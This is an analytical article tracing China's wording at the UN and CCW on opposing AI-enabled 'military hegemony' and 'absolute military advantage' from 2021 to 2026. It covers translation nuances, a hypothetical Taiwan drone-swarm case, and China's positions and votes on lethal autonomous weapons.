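# China's stated opposition to using AI for military hegemony

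## What has China said about AI and military hegemony, and where?

Since December 2021, Chinese diplomats have told United Nations bodies that states should not use artificial intelligence (AI) to seek "absolute military advantage" or "military hegemony". Hegemony (*baquan*) is China's standard diplomatic term for a great power's domination of other states, which China says it will never seek. Some readers take the position as a rule of restraint for every state, including China, while others take it as an accusation against the United States that does not limit China's own military build-up. Ellis (2026) notes in *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis on Chinese political language and autonomous weapons, that earlier research describes China as calling for regulation abroad while developing the weapons at home.

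Much of this dispute hangs on wording, and the wording has moved around a good deal since 2021.

### The forums

The UN Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto, one of which is China. The Council meetings on AI discussed here were debates in which each state read out its position. These speeches put a government's view on record but are not binding.

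The United Nations General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, also collected written views on military AI from states under its resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The Secretary-General summarised them in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It opened for signature in 1981 and had 125 parties at the end of 2021, according to the Chinese news report *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (Huanqiu, 2021). Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new rule. Under the treaty, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree on the exact definition.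 Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that the group had no common understanding even of basic terminology, according to the verbatim record of the *9821st meeting* (2024).

China chose to launch its position on military AI at the CCW, where states discuss lethal autonomous weapons, even though armies also use AI for intelligence, logistics and planning.

### The 2021 position paper

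Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted a position paper to the CCW's sixth review conference, which opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), has a preamble and eight paragraphs of requests on strategic security, military policies, law and ethics, technological security, research and development, risk management, rule-making and international cooperation.

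The paper does not use the phrase "military hegemony", and it covers military advantage and hegemony, which people later combined, in separate paragraphs. Under strategic security, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop and apply military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Its stated reasons concern stability: miscalculation, lost trust, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance. Under military policies, China concedes that countries are "developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities", but asks them to bear in mind that military AI must never serve as "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". It then opposes using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

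Li combined the two ideas in a speech on the day he submitted the paper. According to Huanqiu's account, he called in a single sentence for restraint in developing AI weapons, rejected military AI as a tool for starting wars and seeking hegemony, and opposed using AI to gain absolute military advantage at the expense of others' sovereignty. The paper uses weaker wording, that countries should "refrain" from pursuing such advantage. A quotation in which China "opposes" pursuing it therefore comes from Li's speech, though the difference in substance is small.

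### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The phrase "military hegemony" entered the record in New York on 18 July 2023, at what Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described as the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. (China had hosted an informal one on emerging technologies in 2021.) According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), China's representative Zhang Jun made five points. At the end of the fifth, on peaceful use, he called on all countries to "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony". He did not mention absolute advantage. In his third point, he had also accused some developed countries of already seeking "technological hegemony" by forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technical progress of others.

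Two Chinese statements that autumn used different wording. In October, China's Global AI Governance Initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), called on all countries, especially major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. On 30 November, defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian repeated the call for prudence when a journalist asked for China's position on military AI. He also opposed using an AI lead to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. His answer in the Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) contains neither "hegemony" nor "absolute advantage".

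China referred to hegemony again on 19 December 2024, when Fu Cong insisted in the Security Council that AI must not become "a tool for waging wars and pursuing hegemony", according to the UN Security Council record. This is close to the 2021 sentence, but it covers AI technology as a whole instead of its military applications. The statement again did not mention absolute advantage. Fu asked the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race, which is a milder request than giving up the pursuit of an absolute lead.

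Four months later, China put both ideas in writing again in its submission under resolution 79/239, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The submission reuses much of Fu's speech, including the three headings of guidelines, governance measures and international cooperation, but adds five principles before that material. The first brings back the 2021 request about absolute military advantage and adds the words "through AI". The hegemony sentence comes later, again on its own, and now pairs hegemony with "launching an invasion" instead of waging wars. Of the later texts, this one comes closest to restating the 2021 position paper.

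Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu did not repeat the revived wording when he addressed the Security Council on 24 September. He used neither expression, but he asked major countries to be prudent, warned of an arms race and called for AI to stay under human control. The evidence for his exact words is weaker than for the earlier speeches, because the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript and not an official record. But the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), also lacks both expressions. Ma did cite the 2021 position paper by name, so the omission hardly amounts to a withdrawal.

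The next day Ma returned to the subject of hegemony at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the official summary, which appeared first, he urges countries to oppose AI as "a tool to maintain hegemony" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). The official full text, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), instead has "an instrument of hegemony", without "maintain". The difference matters because only a state that already has hegemony can maintain it, and writers who quote that verb are quoting the ministry's paraphrase. Neither version deals with military AI. Two months later China also left the wording out of the military AI section of its arms control white paper.

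In 2026 China's use of the word "hegemony" moved further from weapons. Fu Cong told the Security Council on 23 September that exclusive technological blocs serve certain major powers' attempt to monopolise technology and "seek digital hegemony" (谋求数字霸权), according to Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), which carried a state television report. On military AI, he called for prudence, for avoiding miscalculation and an arms race, and for humans to keep the final decision. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) has almost the same sentence about blocs but omits the clause on digital hegemony, so that phrase is best treated as reported until it can be checked against a verbatim record. On 24 November Fu spoke of sovereignty instead, opposing the use of technological advantage to violate it, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).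 China had said much the same in the third of its 2021 sentences.

| Date | Speaker or document | Forum | Exact words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2021 | Position paper | CCW | "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage"; "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 18 July 2023 | Zhang Jun | Security Council | "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony" | UN Security Council |
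| 19 December 2024 | Fu Cong | Security Council | "a tool for waging wars and pursuing hegemony" | UN Security Council |
| April 2025 | Submission under resolution 79/239 | General Assembly | "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI"; "a tool for launching an invasion and pursuing hegemony" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 24 September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu | Security Council | Neither expression | United Nations |
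| 25 September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu | Global Dialogue launch | "prevent AI from becoming an instrument of hegemony" | Ma |
| 23 September 2026 | Fu Cong | Security Council | "seek digital hegemony" (translated; as reported) | Jiemian News |
| 24 November 2026 | Fu Cong | Security Council | "oppose using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states" (as reported) | Xinhua |

Presenting one fixed sentence as China's wording everywhere is therefore a misquotation. "Absolute military advantage" appears in the two written papers and in Li's speech presenting the first of them, but in none of the Security Council speeches. The exact phrase "military hegemony" appears once, in Zhang's speech. The closest China comes to a set phrase on military AI is a much milder request that countries, especially major ones, be "prudent and responsible". Some form of that request appears in 2021,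 in both statements of autumn 2023, in December 2024, in April and September 2025, and in September 2026.

### The Chinese terms and their translations

Part of the variation comes from translation. Chinese diplomats often speak in Chinese at these meetings, and UN translators, the foreign ministry and news organisations each produce their own English versions.

"Absolute military advantage" is 绝对军事优势 (*juedui junshi youshi*) in the Chinese text of China's April 2025 submission, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. *Youshi* can mean either advantage or superiority. The foreign ministry has used "advantage" in both papers, while the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reports that Li Song opposed "absolute military superiority". Both English phrases translate the same Chinese phrase, and the difference does not indicate a change of policy.

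*Baquan* is translated into English more consistently, but the Chinese terms that contain it vary. In the Chinese edition of the July 2023 record, UN Security Council (2023), Zhang refers to 军事霸权 (*junshi baquan*, military hegemony) in one place and 科技霸权 (*keji baquan*, technological hegemony) in another. Fu's 2026 phrase "digital hegemony" is another such compound. These are different accusations, and shortening them all to "hegemony" loses the distinction between armed force and control of technology.

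Zhang attributed the pursuit of technological hegemony to 个别发达国家 (*gebie fada guojia*), which can mean one developed country or a few because Chinese nouns have no plural form. The UN translation has "certain developed countries", which could cover several Western states. *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), an English copy of the speech, has "a certain developed country", which clearly refers to the United States.

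A smaller risk is reading too much into the English conjunctions. In 2023 Zhang rejected the use of AI to seek military hegemony "or" to undermine other countries' sovereignty. In the 2025 submission China rejects seeking absolute military advantage "and" undermining the legitimate security interests of others. Read strictly, "or" makes each aim objectionable by itself, while "and" might leave room for a state that seeks an absolute lead without harming anyone's legitimate interests. But the difference comes from the translation, because both Chinese texts have only a list comma at that point.

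### China does not oppose military AI as such

China does not oppose all military use of AI, though the shortest quotations can suggest that it does. Its 2021 position paper accepts advanced weapon systems for legitimate defence. In its April 2025 submission, China speaks of guiding military AI in the proper direction and maximising its benefits while minimising its harms. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, was blunter at UN consultations on 15 June 2026, where he called the military application of AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

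China objects to using military AI for certain purposes and to losing human control over it. In 2021 it asked that humans be able to suspend weapon systems at any time, and in 2023 Zhang wanted to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". China has raised similar objections even when criticising the United States. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about American military use of AI. In his reply, published in the ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he objected to unrestricted militarisation, to AI as a tool for violating sovereignty, and to algorithms with power over life and death.

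In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, the Chinese academics Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse the United States of building AI into its weapons to preserve its military advantage and hegemonic position. They openly advise China both to promote global rules for such weapons and to make a major effort to raise its own capacity for "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese military's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions, weapons and command.

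## What would the phrase rule out, and for whom?

Whether Ding and Jiang can consistently hold both views depends mostly on the meaning of two terms. In Chinese diplomacy, "hegemony" means a way of treating other states, while "absolute military advantage" sounds like an amount of power. A state could therefore have a huge military advantage without being a hegemon in China's sense of the word.

### Hegemony as conduct

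In English-language scholarship a hegemon is usually just the dominant state, and some theorists think a benevolent one is useful. The Chinese *ba*, the first half of *baquan*, is harsher. Nordin (2014), in *Hegemony in Chinese?*, points out that the same character appears in the words for taking over by force, aggressiveness and despotic conduct, so it carries a moral condemnation that the English word lacks. Mao Zedong drew on an old distinction between the hegemon and the benevolent king in December 1972, according to Beijing Review (2025), when he reworked advice to a Ming emperor into the slogan "Dig deep tunnels, store grain everywhere and never seek hegemony". (The tunnels were air raid shelters.)

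In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 10 April 1974, Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping accused the United States and the Soviet Union of "vainly seeking world hegemony" (Deng, 1974, *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China*). He defined a superpower as an imperialist country that everywhere subjects others to aggression, interference, control, subversion or plunder. He said China was not a superpower and would never seek to be one. He added that if China ever did "play the tyrant in the world", other peoples should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it.

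Taken at face value, this is a test China could fail. But Deng tied failure to a change of regime. He said a big socialist country would become a superpower if it went back to capitalism. In 1978 he said more directly that a China that acted like an overlord "would cease to be a socialist country". For a government that considers itself socialist, the charge of hegemony is therefore close to a contradiction in terms.

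Chinese leaders still repeat the pledge. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 8 March 2026 that China would never pursue hegemony however much it grew (CGTN, 2026). Asia News Network's *China releases white paper on arms control in new era* (2025) reports that the government's November 2025 white paper makes the same promise and adds, "A stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces". If that is always true, no amount of Chinese military growth can count as evidence of hegemony.

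The word "hegemony" nearly always describes another country. Nordin finds that Chinese officials and writers apply "hegemonism" to criticism from Japan, Russia or any Western country, as well as to conduct they see as hostile. Americans make the same accusation against China. Harry Harris, then head of US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2016 that "China seeks hegemony in East Asia" (quoted in McKinney, 2018, *What Is Hegemony*).

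### What "absolute" might mean

Neither of China's papers on military AI defines "absolute military advantage". The phrase could mean a lead in every kind of AI weapon, or a lead so large that the other side cannot fight back.

China's statements on related subjects offer the best clues to what the phrase would rule out. Its 2025 statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, rejects "absolute and exclusive security". On nuclear arms, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (Shen, 2026), delivered to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, says that "a certain country" was seeking "an absolute strategic advantage". Shen's examples included stronger nuclear forces, forward-deployed missiles and a global missile defence system. Missile defence is the most revealing example because a state with a working shield could attack without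 fearing retaliation.

If the phrase means the same thing for AI as it does in nuclear diplomacy, an absolute advantage is one that frees its owner from mutual vulnerability. An AI system that could find all of a rival's hidden missile launchers would qualify, but better aiming software for artillery would not. This definition is sensible, but it is an inference, and China has not adopted it for AI.

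The AI texts also contain no measure of advantage and no way to verify restraint. In the same speech, Shen demanded "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding" nuclear cuts from the states with the largest arsenals, and a binding protocol with verification for biological weapons. For military AI he asked only for a governance framework and stronger risk prevention, though software is harder to inspect than warheads.

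### The case for a general rule

China directs both its 2021 position paper and its April 2025 submission at all countries, especially major ones. It counts itself among the major ones. In *Never Seek Hegemony* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has kept its word "as a major country is expected to do". At a 2026 summit on military AI, Chinese delegate Li Chijiang also urged all countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

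Chinese officials have also passed up chances to accuse other countries. When a journalist asked about a possible US-China deal on military AI in November 2023, the defence ministry's spokesman appealed to all countries without criticising any. Judging by Fudan University's summary, Shen did not name any country in his June 2026 speech on military AI either.

The reasons China gives also apply no matter which country leads in AI. If a government fears that a rival's AI could disable its forces before its leaders understand what is happening, it has a motive to strike early in a crisis or to hand more decisions to its own machines. The rival can see this and has the same motive. Ding and Jiang make a version of this argument about the United States, warning that AI in its arsenal could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and make arms build-ups more opaque.

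The Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972 is a precedent for a shared promise. In it, China and the United States agreed that "neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region". Joachim Glaubitz, who studied the clause, reads it as a renunciation by both signatories and notes that the Chinese credited Henry Kissinger with first proposing it.

### The case for a charge against the United States

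Two quotations that critics might use here are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither Zhang nor Shen accused a specific country of using AI to pursue military hegemony. Zhang's 2023 accusation against "a certain developed country" was about barriers to technology, and his separate sentence on military hegemony addressed all countries. Shen accused a "certain country" of seeking an absolute advantage in nuclear arms, but the paragraph on AI in his speech accuses nobody.

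Chinese arms control statements usually use this vocabulary to describe the United States. In May 2026 the *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) again used "absolute strategic advantage", this time about a "nuclear superpower" that China urged to respond to a Russian proposal on what should follow New START, the expired US-Russian arms treaty. The superpower can only be the United States. A week earlier, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (Sun, 2026) had described "one certain major power, obsessed with supremacy".

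Jiang Bin's March 2026 statement for the defence ministry is much better evidence because it is about military AI. Jiang was answering a journalist's question about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let its model be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*.

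Jiang replied that China opposes using a lead in AI to pursue 绝对军事霸权, literally "absolute military hegemony", or to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. The phrase combines the two older ideas, though the ministry's bilingual transcript obscures this by translating *baquan* as "dominance". The English version also includes a demand for human control of all relevant weapon systems, where the Chinese says only that humans should lead in military uses of AI. Jiang did not name the United States in his answer, except when he called *The Terminator* an American film. But the question made it clear which country he meant, and the press understood this, with TRT World running the headline *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*.

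The wording of the UN papers fits the general reading better, while the defence ministry's use of the phrase in March 2026 fits the reading of it as an accusation. Both readings can hold, because a rule against seeking an absolute lead can apply to every government and still barely restrict one that thinks it is behind.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Their main concern was catching up with the United States, not overtaking it. The articles are not official policy and the sample ends in 2022, so it cannot establish how Beijing sees the balance now. But it shows how a state could pursue military AI urgently while sincerely denying that it seeks absolute advantage. However, there is no agreed point at which a state has caught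 up, especially when each side keeps its best systems secret.

### A drone swarm for a war over Taiwan

One hypothetical case is a swarm of several thousand cheap drones that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, builds for a conflict over Taiwan. AI guides the drones to ships, radars and air defences, and they keep attacking if they lose contact with their operators. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) describes a similar proposal in an article on a PLA website, which recommended massing several types of drone against chosen targets in first strikes at sea and letting them act independently when communications fail.

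Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing regards it as part of China. That matters for almost every clause:

- Absolute military advantage. The swarm might be decisive in the Taiwan Strait, but Beijing could answer that a local advantage is not an absolute one, particularly while the United States has powerful forces of its own. Without a definition, nobody can show that this answer is wrong.
- "Legitimate defense capabilities". China allows these in both papers, without saying what makes a capability legitimate. Beijing already presents forces facing Taiwan in such terms: Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, note that official coverage of two new destroyers' training referred to deterring "Taiwan independence". The swarm would fit under the same heading.
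- Starting a war. The 2021 sentence against using AI as "a tool to start a war" is the most awkward for Beijing, because it does not specify a war against another country. The 2025 version is easier to satisfy. In English it concerns "launching an invasion", but the Chinese original has 侵略他国, "invading other countries", and Beijing does not count Taiwan as one.
- Sovereignty. This clause also covers only "other countries", so in Beijing's view an attack on Taiwan would not breach it. A strike on an American or Japanese base would be another matter, and China would then have to argue self-defence.
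- Human control. Drones that go on attacking after losing contact would have trouble meeting China's 2021 request that people be able to suspend weapon systems at any time. Here the words do constrain the design, subject to how China defines the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable.

The reasons behind the phrase would still count against the swarm. Taiwan and the United States would probably respond by building more drones and countermeasures, and fast autonomous attacks would leave leaders less time to correct a mistake. A Chinese official who took the general reading seriously could cite the texts to object to the project on those grounds, although the texts do not prohibit it.

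If the United States built the same swarm to help defend Taiwan, Washington could call it legitimate defence, while Beijing could call it AI used against China's sovereignty. Shen's February speech suggests how Beijing would argue this. He said that a Japanese leader's talk of military intervention over Taiwan "directly challenges China's sovereignty". Each government could therefore approve its own drones and condemn the other's identical ones without contradicting the text.

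### Criticism of the wording, and an answer

The looseness drew criticism immediately. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the position paper "gibberish" and complained that it did not restrict machines that choose and fire on targets. This criticism is too harsh because it overlooks the paper's request for human control, but the paper does not ban such weapons. The article added that the United States had no law against them either.

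Megha Pardhi, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution, made a more careful case in Asia Times. She argued that a general rule about "military AI" is hard to apply because AI is a collection of techniques, most of which have civilian uses. The face recognition that checks people at a security gate can also pick out a leader to kill. She thought the paper's caveats "might in effect render it meaningless". She compared the sentence about starting wars to a nuclear no-first-use pledge, and doubted that such a promise would be credible for AI. She thought Beijing was probably motivated by fear of falling behind, but still considered it prudent to agree on a few common rules.

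The best reply to both critics is that broad principles often come before precise rules. In 2021 China asked for a "universal international regime" to follow later, and its 2025 submission moves from principles to risk-based testing and different levels of control for different systems. Other governments have not got much further. *Military AI Governance in 2024* (Harjani, 2025) found that progress that year was mainly in norms of behaviour, with little prospect of binding agreements. Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'* reported that Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, still thought in 2026 that a major convention was unlikely in the short term.

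This reply is enough to show that the 2021 paper has some value, but it gets weaker with time. A first statement of principle can reasonably leave its terms undefined. By 2025, though, China had had more than three years to explain what would make an advantage absolute or a defence capability legitimate, and it explained neither in its new submission.

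## Has China acted on the principle in arms control talks?

The best evidence comes from the CCW talks, where China took a position on lethal autonomous weapons five years before it had one on military AI as a whole. The talks are an imperfect test of the principle because they deal with the laws of war, not with how far one army may get ahead of another. But they show how much restraint China will accept when other states propose written rules.

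### From a ban on use to a five-part test

At the CCW's fifth review conference in December 2016, China supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) named the treaty's protocol on blinding laser weapons as the model. In the paper, China argued that an autonomous weapon cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain, may not be able to tell soldiers from civilians, and makes wars cheaper and easier to start. It also said that governments' own legal reviews of new weapons could not solve the problem because they vary from state to state and are not binding.

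At the GGE in April 2018, the Chinese delegation explicitly favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. The laser protocol similarly prohibits use and transfer but not development. That may be enough for a humanitarian treaty, but it does much less to restrain military advantage, because a government can build and stockpile a weapon it has promised not to use, and its rivals have to plan in case it breaks the promise.

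Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It gives the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
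- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics. It says the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these, so more could be added. If a weapon had to have those as well, the ban would cover even fewer weapons.

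Suppose a drone circles over a town and kills people without human approval. Its software is so bad that it attacks anyone who moves, and it keeps changing in ways its makers did not foresee. If the operator has a button to call it back, the drone can be terminated and so falls outside the ban, even if the operator is watching forty drones and has no realistic chance of pressing the button in time.

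The drone would not be "acceptable" either, because China requires an acceptable weapon to stay under human control, allow humans to suspend it at any time, and comply with the laws of war. The drone therefore falls between the two classes, where the paper proposes no new prohibition. The hypothetical Taiwan swarm also falls between them, but for a different reason. Nobody can stop it after it loses contact, but it selects ships and radars instead of killing regardless of target.

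Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, because they could neither stop it nor predict what it would do. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China, like any other country, would therefore give up very little under the proposed ban.

In its 2022 paper, China says that countries should "decide on their own specific measures" for everything it considers acceptable. This is a big change from 2016, when China treated the weakness of national measures as a reason for a treaty.

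### Mako's criticism and China's case for definitions first

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, criticised the test in March 2026 in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. He calls it "a remarkably narrow line" and says China kept it unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions. In his view, the test leaves out a wide range of weapons that could fail to tell civilians from fighters or behave unpredictably in cluttered surroundings. Many of these weapons, he says, are under development in China.

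Mako also thinks China's wording fits human supervision of a machine better than human approval of each strike. Supervision makes it harder to say which commander is responsible for an unlawful attack. Outsiders can't easily check, because China reveals little about its legal reviews of new weapons. He says much the same of the other major powers.

Mako is right that the test is narrow. His explanation, that Beijing is avoiding limits on the PLA's ambitions, is plausible but harder to establish, since a government sincerely worried about sweeping definitions might have written the same paper. He is too generous in crediting China with a steady commitment to "Meaningful Human Control". The 2016 paper rejected that phrase as vague, and the 2022 paper uses only "human control".

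China argues that states have to know what they are regulating. The 2022 paper points out that much of the technology has civilian uses, and predicts that agreement will get harder as the discussion broadens. Some autonomy is harmless, as in a drone that only gathers intelligence, and the paper warns that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. China wants the GGE to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, and those aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. This request is reasonable, because a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles raises different problems from a drone that hunts people.

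In its October 2025 *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first seek consensus on working characterisations of the weapons and on the scope of regulation.

The GGE met the first half of that condition on 4 September 2026. Its report, adopted by consensus, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and that may cause death. The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A weapon with an off switch can fall under this description. China accepted it as a description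 of the whole category, not as a list of what to ban.

The group has still not agreed on what to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had confirmed only general principles, and wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. China can no longer cite a lack of agreement on what these weapons are, though it can still argue that conditions are immature.

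### Votes and signatures

The General Assembly's First Committee decides by majority, so a state can show its preference by voting but cannot block a text alone. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN and produce non-binding declarations. China has supported one of the five texts below.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
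| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee draft L.41, on completing elements of an autonomous weapons instrument | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |

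Draft L.41 won 156 votes, and Russia also voted against it, according to the Lieber Institute. The 2026 resolution received slightly more support, with 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined the United States in opposing it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

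China's 2025 abstention broadly fits its position, because the GGE had not yet agreed on a characterisation. The 2026 abstention is harder to explain, because the GGE had agreed on one eight weeks earlier. The 2026 resolution also called on the CCW, China's preferred forum, to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", without requiring that instrument to be binding. A government waiting only for definitions could have voted yes, at least with a statement that the scope still needed work.

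At the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration. According to Geopolitechs, Li Chijiang appealed there against seeking absolute military advantage and said that China would advance its own "military intelligentization" while staying out of an AI arms race and keeping its policy transparent.

The same article summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter. Jin argues that China found "responsible use" too vague and saw nothing in the declaration to offset the lead of countries that moved first, so signing might lock in Western technological hegemony. He adds that China is catching up fast in military AI and needs to remain free to develop and deploy it independently.

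Jin is a journalist, and his reasons are not an official statement. He accuses Washington of refusing to sign in order to keep its freedom of action, then gives nearly the same reason for Beijing. The complaint about vagueness is also awkward for the Chinese government, which has never defined "absolute". His stronger point is that accepting the same limits today would be unfair, because whoever is ahead would stay ahead. This fits China's objection to hegemony, but it is an argument for letting the second-placed country build more, and it doesn't indicate when that country should stop.

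### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference had to decide what the GGE should do next. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted one in 2027. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document more easily and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

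Before the conference, China's position was between those of Russia and Austria. At the preparatory committee in September, it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript. The next day it asked for "a mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Austria called for a mandate to negotiate and warned that more deliberation would settle nothing. China took neither position, and its wording was compatible with almost any outcome.

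The conference went badly from its opening on 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

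States adopted that version. The GGE will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it is also to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements, which call for responsible human command, limits on target types and on the duration and area of an operation, and the ability to deactivate a weapon "where feasible". That qualifier makes the last element weaker than China's own demand that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

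China should not be listed among the states that blocked negotiations. Løvold blames Russia and the United States, and the activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also single out those two. Neither article mentions China. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty and would have had little reason to protect China. This is only modest evidence, because the decisive bargaining took place in private. Nor does it show that China defended the stronger text, since if China had doubts about a protocol, it did not need to voice them while Russia was objecting.

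Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will now have to look outside the CCW. China has a strong reason not to follow them, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A treaty without the United States and Russia would restrict China, if it joined, but not them. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting accordingly calls the convention the most appropriate forum and asks states to adhere to "consensus-building". Requiring consensus also lets the United States veto rules meant to restrain it, and gives China the same veto.

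Neither this paper nor the 2022 one mentions absolute military advantage or proposes a rule based on it.

### Talks with the United States

A rule against seeking an absolute lead would matter most for China and the United States, the two countries best placed to gain one. Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued at a Beijing event in mid-2026 that the two countries should lead the rule-making. Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute suggested that they discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Those thresholds would at least make it clearer what counts as an "absolute" lead.

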